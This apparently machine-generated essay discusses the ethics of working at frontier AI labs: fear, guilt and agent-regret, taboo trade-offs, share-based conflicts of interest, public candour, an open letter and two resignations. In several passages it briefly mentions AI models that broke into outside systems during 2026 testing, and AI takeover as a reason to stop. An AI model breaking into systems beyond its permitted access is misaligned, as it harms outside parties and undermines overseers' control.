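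Some experimental evidence suggests that people can adjust their precautions to the size of a danger. In one laboratory task, volunteers learned how likely a burst of loud noise was and how loud it would be. They could spend a virtual coin to reduce the danger, but this left them with less protection in later rounds. They were more likely to spend the coin when the combination of likelihood and loudness made the danger greater. Research on climate change points to a less helpful effect of fear. People frightened by the news, conservatives in particular, tend to turn to denial, distraction, or alcohol and drugs. Defenders of frightening messages usually say that the message should come with something effective for the audience to do.

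None of this evidence is about AI researchers choosing jobs. The volunteers faced a burst of noise within seconds and could learn from experience, which is impossible with extinction. If fear paralyses people mainly when they see nothing useful to do, an engineer at a frontier lab is less likely to be paralysed than someone reading about the climate. This suggests that a period of real fear before she decides would do her more good than harm, but that is a guess from studies of very different situations.

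### Dirty hands

Fear for humanity would fit anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate, whatever their job. Whether guilt or regret fits depends on what a person has done. *Political Action* (1973), by the political philosopher Michael Walzer, gives the best-known account of guilt after a justified choice. In his example, a politician learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, set to go off within a day. He has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it because otherwise the people in the buildings may die.

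Walzer thinks that the politician did what he should have done but is still guilty of a moral crime, so his hands are dirty. He ought to feel guilty, and other people can tell from his guilt that he is a good man. If he cared only about results, he would pretend that his hands were clean, but he would have let the bombs go off if keeping them clean were all he cared about. Walzer also thinks that he should be punished in some way, though there is no obvious authority to punish him.

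The guilt is one form of moral remainder, which is what a person still owes or should feel after making a justified choice that wrongs someone. Williams argued in the 1960s that when two obligations conflict, acting on the stronger one doesn't make the other disappear. For example, a father breaks a promise to take his daughter to the zoo because he has to drive an injured stranger to hospital. He made the right choice, but he still owes his daughter an apology, and perhaps a trip to the zoo another day.

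Walzer's politician sacrifices the prisoner to save other people, whereas the work of a safety researcher who chose rightly mostly helps the same people it endangers. In the invented example of a safety job, her work made everyone alive slightly safer. Nobody is made worse off to protect the rest, except possibly very old people, who might have died peacefully before a slower race ended.

People might still have a complaint that nobody asked them, though the company imposes the risk, and how far she is complicit is disputed. If she is complicit, her remainder is like the father's. She can't get everyone's permission, but she can tell people candidly what she knows about the danger and support laws that would give them a say.

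### Guilt, regret and grief

Many philosophers would say that a person who claims "I did the right thing and I feel guilty about it" is confused. Sedgwick's *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* sets out a view on which judging an act to be wrong is believing that guilt would be a fitting response to it. On this view, if the researcher believes that taking her job was not wrong, she believes that guilt doesn't fit. Her guilt may persist, as a fear of flying can persist in someone who knows that planes are safe, but she should try to get over it.

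The best reply is that a choice can be right overall and still wrong somebody. The father was right to go to the hospital, but he let his daughter down, and he feels guilty about that. Defenders of the objection could call his feeling regret, but regret alone wouldn't explain why he owes her an apology and a sympathetic passer-by doesn't. The reply therefore works when a particular person had a claim that went unmet. It doesn't show that everyone who makes a hard choice should feel guilty, and a safety researcher who has wronged nobody has no reason to.

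She may have reason to feel something else, which Williams calls agent-regret in *Moral Luck*. He describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of the death regrets it, but the driver will feel something that no spectator can, because he caused it. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think worse of him if he accepted this too easily. He may also want to do something for the child's family.

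Agent-regret doesn't imply wrongdoing, so the objection to guilt doesn't apply to it. But it does require that something bad has happened. Researchers can feel it only about smaller harms along the way, because an AI catastrophe will either never happen or leave no one alive to regret it. A careful engineer who had helped to build one of the tests during which models broke into outside systems in 2026 might feel agent-regret about the break-in, even if no reasonable check would have prevented it. If Christiano's work on RLHF hastened the race, agent-regret about that would fit him but not Habryka, even if the research was the right thing to do.

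For a safety researcher who has wronged nobody, and whose work has not yet caused harm, the fitting emotions that remain are fear, and sorrow that the work is necessary. That sorrow is the closest to the grief that critics look for, and it fits people outside the labs just as well. Pál-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that which emotions are fitting for a person depends on that person's cares and commitments. On that view, a researcher who has given her career to preventing extinction may have reason for stronger sorrow than a colleague who came for the mathematics. But a person's cares can't settle the matter entirely, because then someone who cared about nobody would have no reason to feel bad about anything.

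A capabilities researcher who makes models stronger so that a more careful company stays ahead is much closer to Walzer's politician, because he adds to the danger as a means of reducing it. But a person has dirty hands in Walzer's sense only if he was right to act. If the researcher's reasons don't justify the job, he has simply done wrong, however terrible he feels about it, and the fitting emotion is ordinary guilt.

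His guilt would also have to affect what he does next. Mason says that guilt aims at making amends, and gives the example of Beatrice, who sees that she has committed a very grave offence but has only a weak urge to put it right. Her guilt doesn't fit, even though she is correct about the offence. An engineer who regularly confesses to friends that his work may kill them, but keeps doing it without considering a change, is in the same position. Unlike Walzer's politician, who gave his order once, the engineer renews his choice each day, so the obvious first step towards making amends is to stop.

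Many capabilities researchers don't know whether their work is justified. The Anthropic employee who put a 25% chance on his own work being a horrible mistake can't coherently feel guilty, since he thinks he is probably doing good. But he has left the question open, which is Fritz's condition for fitting worry. He should worry about what he is doing as well as about what AI might do. More safety research might ease his worry about AI, but only examining his own reasons more carefully could properly ease his worry about his work.

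## What taking the danger seriously would change in the decision

A researcher considering a lab job will probably weigh the good her work might do, her salary and what she would learn against the chance that the company helps to kill everyone. Some critics think she has already gone wrong by doing this, whatever she feels and whichever way she decides. If she has left out only a feeling, she could add fear or sorrow and reach the same decision, but leaving out a reason could make the decision itself wrong.

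### What a list of costs and benefits can leave out

Suppose someone offers a juror money to acquit a guilty man. She weighs the money against the damage to justice, finds the damage slightly greater, and refuses. She did the right thing, but she shouldn't have given the money any weight. Critics of lab staff can similarly argue that helping to impose a risk of death on people who haven't accepted it is a grave wrong, and that someone who weighs it against her salary treats it as something a high enough salary could outweigh.

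This is less of a worry than it sounds. One reader of Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic said that the company was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. The engineer in the invented example added 2,400 expected deaths by taking her job. For a year's pay to outweigh that, each life would have to be worth less than about $230, so anyone who honestly weighs the two together will find that the salary hardly counts. The salary does more damage earlier, by biasing her estimate of how easily the company could replace her, because a small change in that estimate removes the 2,400 deaths from her calculation.

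The critic has a better case about consent. An estimate of expected deaths is the same whether or not the people at risk agreed to the risk. The researcher could include the lack of consent in her estimate, but she would have to decide how many lives it was worth, and the critic denies that consent can be measured that way. A reasonable critic can still accept that saving lives sometimes justifies wronging people. Even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot one prisoner to save nineteen. But the critic can insist that a salary or an interesting problem never justifies wronging people.

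Williams's best-known objection to this sort of reasoning concerns a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. In the You On AI Encyclopedia's summary, *One Thought Too Many*, the man saves his wife and explains that morality permits people to favour their loved ones in an emergency. Williams replied that this was "one thought too many". A loving husband would save her because she is his wife, without checking whether he was allowed to.

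A parent who had to check a salary offer before she cared that her work might kill her children would also be having one thought too many. But the husband knows which act will save his wife, whereas a researcher who is afraid for her children doesn't know whether they would be safer if she joined the lab or refused, so her love for them is a reason to think harder. Williams's objection therefore counts against considering some items on the list, such as pay, but not against estimating what the job would do. He also offers no general rule for deciding which thoughts are excessive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

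### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a choice between money and something people hold sacred a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a tragic one. In one experiment on how people react to such choices, 228 participants read about a hospital manager. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two desperately ill boys, aged five and six. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a transplant to save the five-year-old, or on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors.

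The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Each person read one of the eight resulting versions, then rated Robert and his decision on seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage.

| Robert's choice | Average outrage if he decided quickly | Average outrage if he thought for a long time |
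|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the hospital's money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or the other boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over a choice between two children, but worse of him for agonising over a choice between a child and money. They were angriest (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money, and least angry (1.51) when he quickly chose to save Johnny. Readers were also especially willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign when Robert had thought for a long time about the money, even if he had then saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely contemplating such a trade-off can make people feel contaminated.

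A safety researcher faces a tragic trade-off when she weighs the lives her work might save against the lives her company might endanger, and this study suggests that most people would respect her for taking her time. An engineer who weighs the danger against his pay faces a taboo trade-off. Critics who find a calm list of pros and cons repellent may therefore be reacting to the inclusion of salary rather than to the calculation itself.

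But the experiment didn't test whether Robert deserved the outrage. A million dollars' worth of equipment might save more children than one transplant, and a manager who refused to consider that could let more children die. People also disagree about what is taboo. In another of the team's experiments, student activists judged deals such as selling votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The deals outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians, though there were only 12 libertarians. People who talk about expected deaths all day may have stopped noticing something that would shock most others, so they have a reason to listen to outsiders, even though the outsiders may be wrong.

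People can also disguise a taboo trade-off as a tragic one. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. An engineer who wants a well-paid and fascinating job can tell himself and his friends that he is making a painful choice for humanity's sake. He can test this by asking whether he would still take the job without the pay, the prestige and the pleasure of the work, because if he wouldn't, he isn't making a tragic choice.

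Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning can reply that comparing options carefully is how to take a decision seriously when lives depend on it. Carlsmith remembers a dinner where Open Philanthropy colleagues who made global health grants were discussing a particular grant. He was struck by how much they felt the weight of the decision, because real children would live or die by it. His own work dealt with risks on such a broad scale that he found it easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes. His colleagues had to compare grants, since money spent on one couldn't go to another, and they still cared about the children.

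That is a good answer to anyone who objects to making comparisons at all. If a safety researcher might prevent deaths by taking a job, she can't avoid responsibility by refusing to work out whether she would. But her comparison is serious only if she fairly considers refusing the job and working against the company, and asks whether she would wrong anyone as well as how many people she would save.

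### Carlsmith's essay as a test case

Carlsmith wrote his essay in the calm style that critics distrust, with headline arguments, counterarguments and 25 footnotes. In it he also says that his new employer might help cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Near the end he says part of him is excited about the job but another part feels "heavier", because "This is not a game humanity is ready to play." He is also troubled that AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

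So the mood isn't missing, but it's harder to say whether he leaves out a reason. He recognises that a job with good effects might still be impermissible, which is the critics' main point. But he says he won't settle the question in detail, and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. He lists the most important objection without answering it, and this is a flaw in his argument that expressing more anguish wouldn't have fixed.

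The reader who thought the essay made a full case for refusing the job also claimed that Carlsmith knew, deep down, that taking it was unconscionable. Sixteen people disagreed with this comment and three agreed, which the critic found odd because the essay itself had six disagreements and three agreements. Someone explained that the comment accused Carlsmith of rationalising an immoral choice, and a person could reject that accusation while also disagreeing with the essay. Another reader gave the simplest explanation for Carlsmith's decision, which is that he and his critic weigh the same objections differently. If the critic weighs them better, Carlsmith made a mistake, but that alone doesn't show bad faith.

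A friendlier reader wrote that the move felt like good news because Carlsmith seemed exceptionally thoughtful and earnest. That may be a worse error. A thoughtful person can make a bad decision, and the quality of Carlsmith's reflections is poor evidence of what his work will do.

Elmore, of PauseAI US, once wrote that it should hurt to work with AI companies, and that people should be looking for excuses not to, even if they think they have an important reason to do so. Carlsmith's heaviness suggests that it does hurt him. Readers can't tell from an essay whether he will keep looking for reasons to leave, and they would learn more from what he and his colleagues do.

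### Deciding in advance when to leave

Someone who takes the danger seriously can set conditions for leaving before she starts. Carlsmith sets one fairly clear condition: he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if he finds he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants to. He also hopes that if he concludes the job was a mistake, he will simply admit it and leave. But if he does leave, he expects it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because of the ethics of working at a company that builds advanced AI. He doesn't name any event at Anthropic that would make him leave.

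Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, came closer when an interviewer asked at what level of capability the company should stop. Speaking for himself, he said that capability alone wouldn't decide it, because it might be safe to continue even with a very powerful AI if there were strong evidence that it wasn't trying to take over. If an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to, he would no longer want to be part of the project. Between these cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might prompt governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. He didn't think he could draw a line in advance.

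Karnofsky is probably right that no single test result could settle the matter. But a company is most likely to find itself in the grey area, where his decision would depend on a political forecast made under pressure, among colleagues who wanted to continue. An employee could write down simpler conditions for reconsidering, such as the company overruling a written warning from her team, weakening a published safety commitment, or lobbying against a law that would also bind its rivals.

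Such a list would have been useful in 2026. An Anthropic employee who had written in January that she would reconsider her job if the company weakened its pledge to pause would have had to reconsider in February. If she had also listed a model breaking into outside systems, she would have had to reconsider again in the summer. Without a list, she could have got used to each event as it happened. It would be better to promise to make the case for staying again from scratch, to someone outside the company who is willing to tell her that it isn't good enough, than to promise to resign automatically. The company might respond well, as Anthropic did when it paused some of its testing after the break-ins.

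### Shares, status and friends

Employees at AI companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, so many of them lose money if the company sacrifices growth for safety. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of shares, and the price would fall by 5% if she recommended delaying a model. Her recommendation would cost her $200,000.

Carlsmith said he would arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic, or to see its shares lose value. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since someone who helps judge a model's safety should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said there was too much money at stake to turn down casually. His reasons for wanting it included giving a lot of it away, his own freedom and security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He decided to accept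 the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better.

That was an unusually honest answer, but it brings back a taboo trade-off. He was accepting some risk of biased judgement about human survival, partly for private reasons, though he wasn't directly choosing between money and lives. Giving the money away would solve only part of the problem. Another Anthropic employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, which removes much of the selfish motive. But someone who plans to do good with her shares still has a reason to want their price to rise.

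The same employee said that when he argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, he didn't notice the value of his shares affecting him at all. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this and said he was biased in many other ways, including by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know, all of which he thought mattered far more than the shares.

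He may be right about that. A former OpenAI employee wrote that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone. He had struggled with this himself, and thought that peer pressure, money and status strongly affected even people who believed they were immune. Nobody in these discussions measured these effects, and insiders may find it easier to admit being swayed by friends than by money. But selling shares is much quicker than replacing the people whose respect you want. Carlsmith sensibly plans to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views on AI, and this would work better if some of them thought he should leave.

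Refusing shares may also have drawbacks. Carlsmith pointed out that if only safety staff gave them up, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, which would put off good researchers who care about both safety and money. Another reader thought that an employee who argues for a costly delay is more persuasive to colleagues if she will lose money too. Companies could avoid the first problem by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. The second is a reason for some employees to keep their shares, but it doesn't apply to those who judge whether a model is safe, because judging correctly matters more in their work than persuading colleagues.

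### Telling the public

Another test is whether someone says in public what she believes in private. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) says that many people who understand the danger are cowardly in how they talk about it. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which a person can do politely and without exaggerating. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone fails this test if she tells a senator only that terrorists might misuse AI.

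Soares gives an example of courageous speech from a person trying to build superintelligence, who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards it and that ideally all the AI companies would shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next guy. Soares calls the action perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement courageous, provided the speaker means it. Carlsmith passes this test, since he wrote that in a wiser world, no company now trying to build superintelligence would be allowed to. Hubinger also passes, with a statement a few lines long.

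Soares argues that candour is also effective. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their blunt book on extinction. Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified support and one had no time. This is a small sample, and Soares was promoting the book. A friend who had helped draft a failed California AI bill concluded instead that it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Even if candour doesn't persuade politicians, lab staff owe it to people whose lives they think they are endangering. One commenter, who disagrees with Soares about a good deal, pointed out that candour only requires people to say plainly what they believe, even if they don't believe that everyone will die.

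To do that, they must be free to speak. Carlsmith says that Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones, which partly answers Elmore's allegation. He warns that social pressure can still restrict what staff say. He also thinks a company that raises the alarm too often may lose its credibility, which is a respectable excuse for silence. That excuse is reasonable for a week or a month, but someone who has used it for years should ask herself what she plans to use that credibility for.

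### The July letter

In July, Marks and more than a thousand other lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on pacing AI development. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories came from both the safety and capabilities sides of the labs. They included Jan Leike and Chris Olah, who work on safety at Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose companies build some of the most powerful models.

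Employees risked little by signing the letter, and signing it didn't show much courage in those whose chief executives liked it. Amodei signed it himself. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

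The letter was also cautious. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and they didn't mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this wise because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The signatories did disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed anyway, preferring a planned approach to a panic.

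By Soares's standard, most signatories still had more to say, and some said it in the comments attached to their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in "a deadly race" and that people had to coordinate to survive. Through the letter, each signatory also learned that a thousand others would support coordination, which individual candour can't achieve. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and added that the labs should start designing the mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government.

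An earlier petition, the Statement on Superintelligence, was a harder test. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, although the ban would have outlawed what their employers were trying to build. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he wanted to think through what kind of public support such a rule should require, and that he might still sign. That is a real question, but most petitions contain some doubtful clause, so people who wait for one without any will rarely sign.

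### Two resignations from Anthropic

Resigning is the most dramatic way to show that one takes the danger seriously, and the two best-known resignations from Anthropic in 2026 were very different. Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some conflict of interest, but a campaign to slow down the whole industry is unlikely to make those shares more valuable.

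Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, left on 9 February after about two years, long enough for some shares to have vested if the same rule applied to him. His farewell letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, doesn't mention shares. He wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", but gave no examples. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma said that he had written about these problems in internal documents, including one on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency, but that confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them.

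Newspapers made his letter sound more like Coxon's than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) says he cited concerns about bioterrorism. But he listed his work on defences against bioterrorism among his achievements, and he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not just AI. He thanked his colleagues for their kindness and said he hoped to study poetry. He hadn't expected so many people to read the letter, and he responded to the attention by announcing a period of silence.

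Coxon's resignation is much better evidence than Sharma's of taking the danger from AI seriously. Coxon gave up money, said exactly what he feared and went on to campaign about it. Sharma may also have taken the danger seriously, since he had tried to change the company from inside and was mainly saying goodbye. But his warning didn't say which values Anthropic had set aside, or when, so outsiders could do little with it. People who may one day want to warn the public should therefore read the confidentiality terms before they accept the job, while the company still has a reason to negotiate.

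A sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. Coxon could be wrong about what Anthropic should do, and Hubinger may be doing more good by staying.

### Whether safety and capabilities staff should meet the same tests

Critics have put most of these questions to people who work on safety. Readers asked Carlsmith about his shares, his conditions for leaving and the petitions he had signed because he had written a long essay that invited such questions. Engineers who join a pretraining team seldom publish such essays, so critics question them less, though their work adds more directly to the danger.

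Safety and capabilities staff should be equally candid about the danger. An engineer who thinks his work might kill people has at least as much reason to tell them so as a safety researcher does. The rules on owning company shares should depend on a person's influence over safety decisions, not on her team. An evaluator whose report could delay a release needs to be independent, and so do the executives who read it. Carlsmith noted that the conflict of interest is worst among a company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most power.

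Capabilities staff should need less reason to leave than safety staff. A safety researcher has a presumption in her favour, so she can reasonably stay until something shows that her work is doing harm. An engineer who makes models stronger has no such presumption, so if he believes what Hubinger believes, he needs positive evidence that his work reduces the danger. If he can't find it, he should leave, even if the company has broken no promises. Giving away his shares and speaking bluntly to the public would show that he was sincere, but he would still be making the models stronger.
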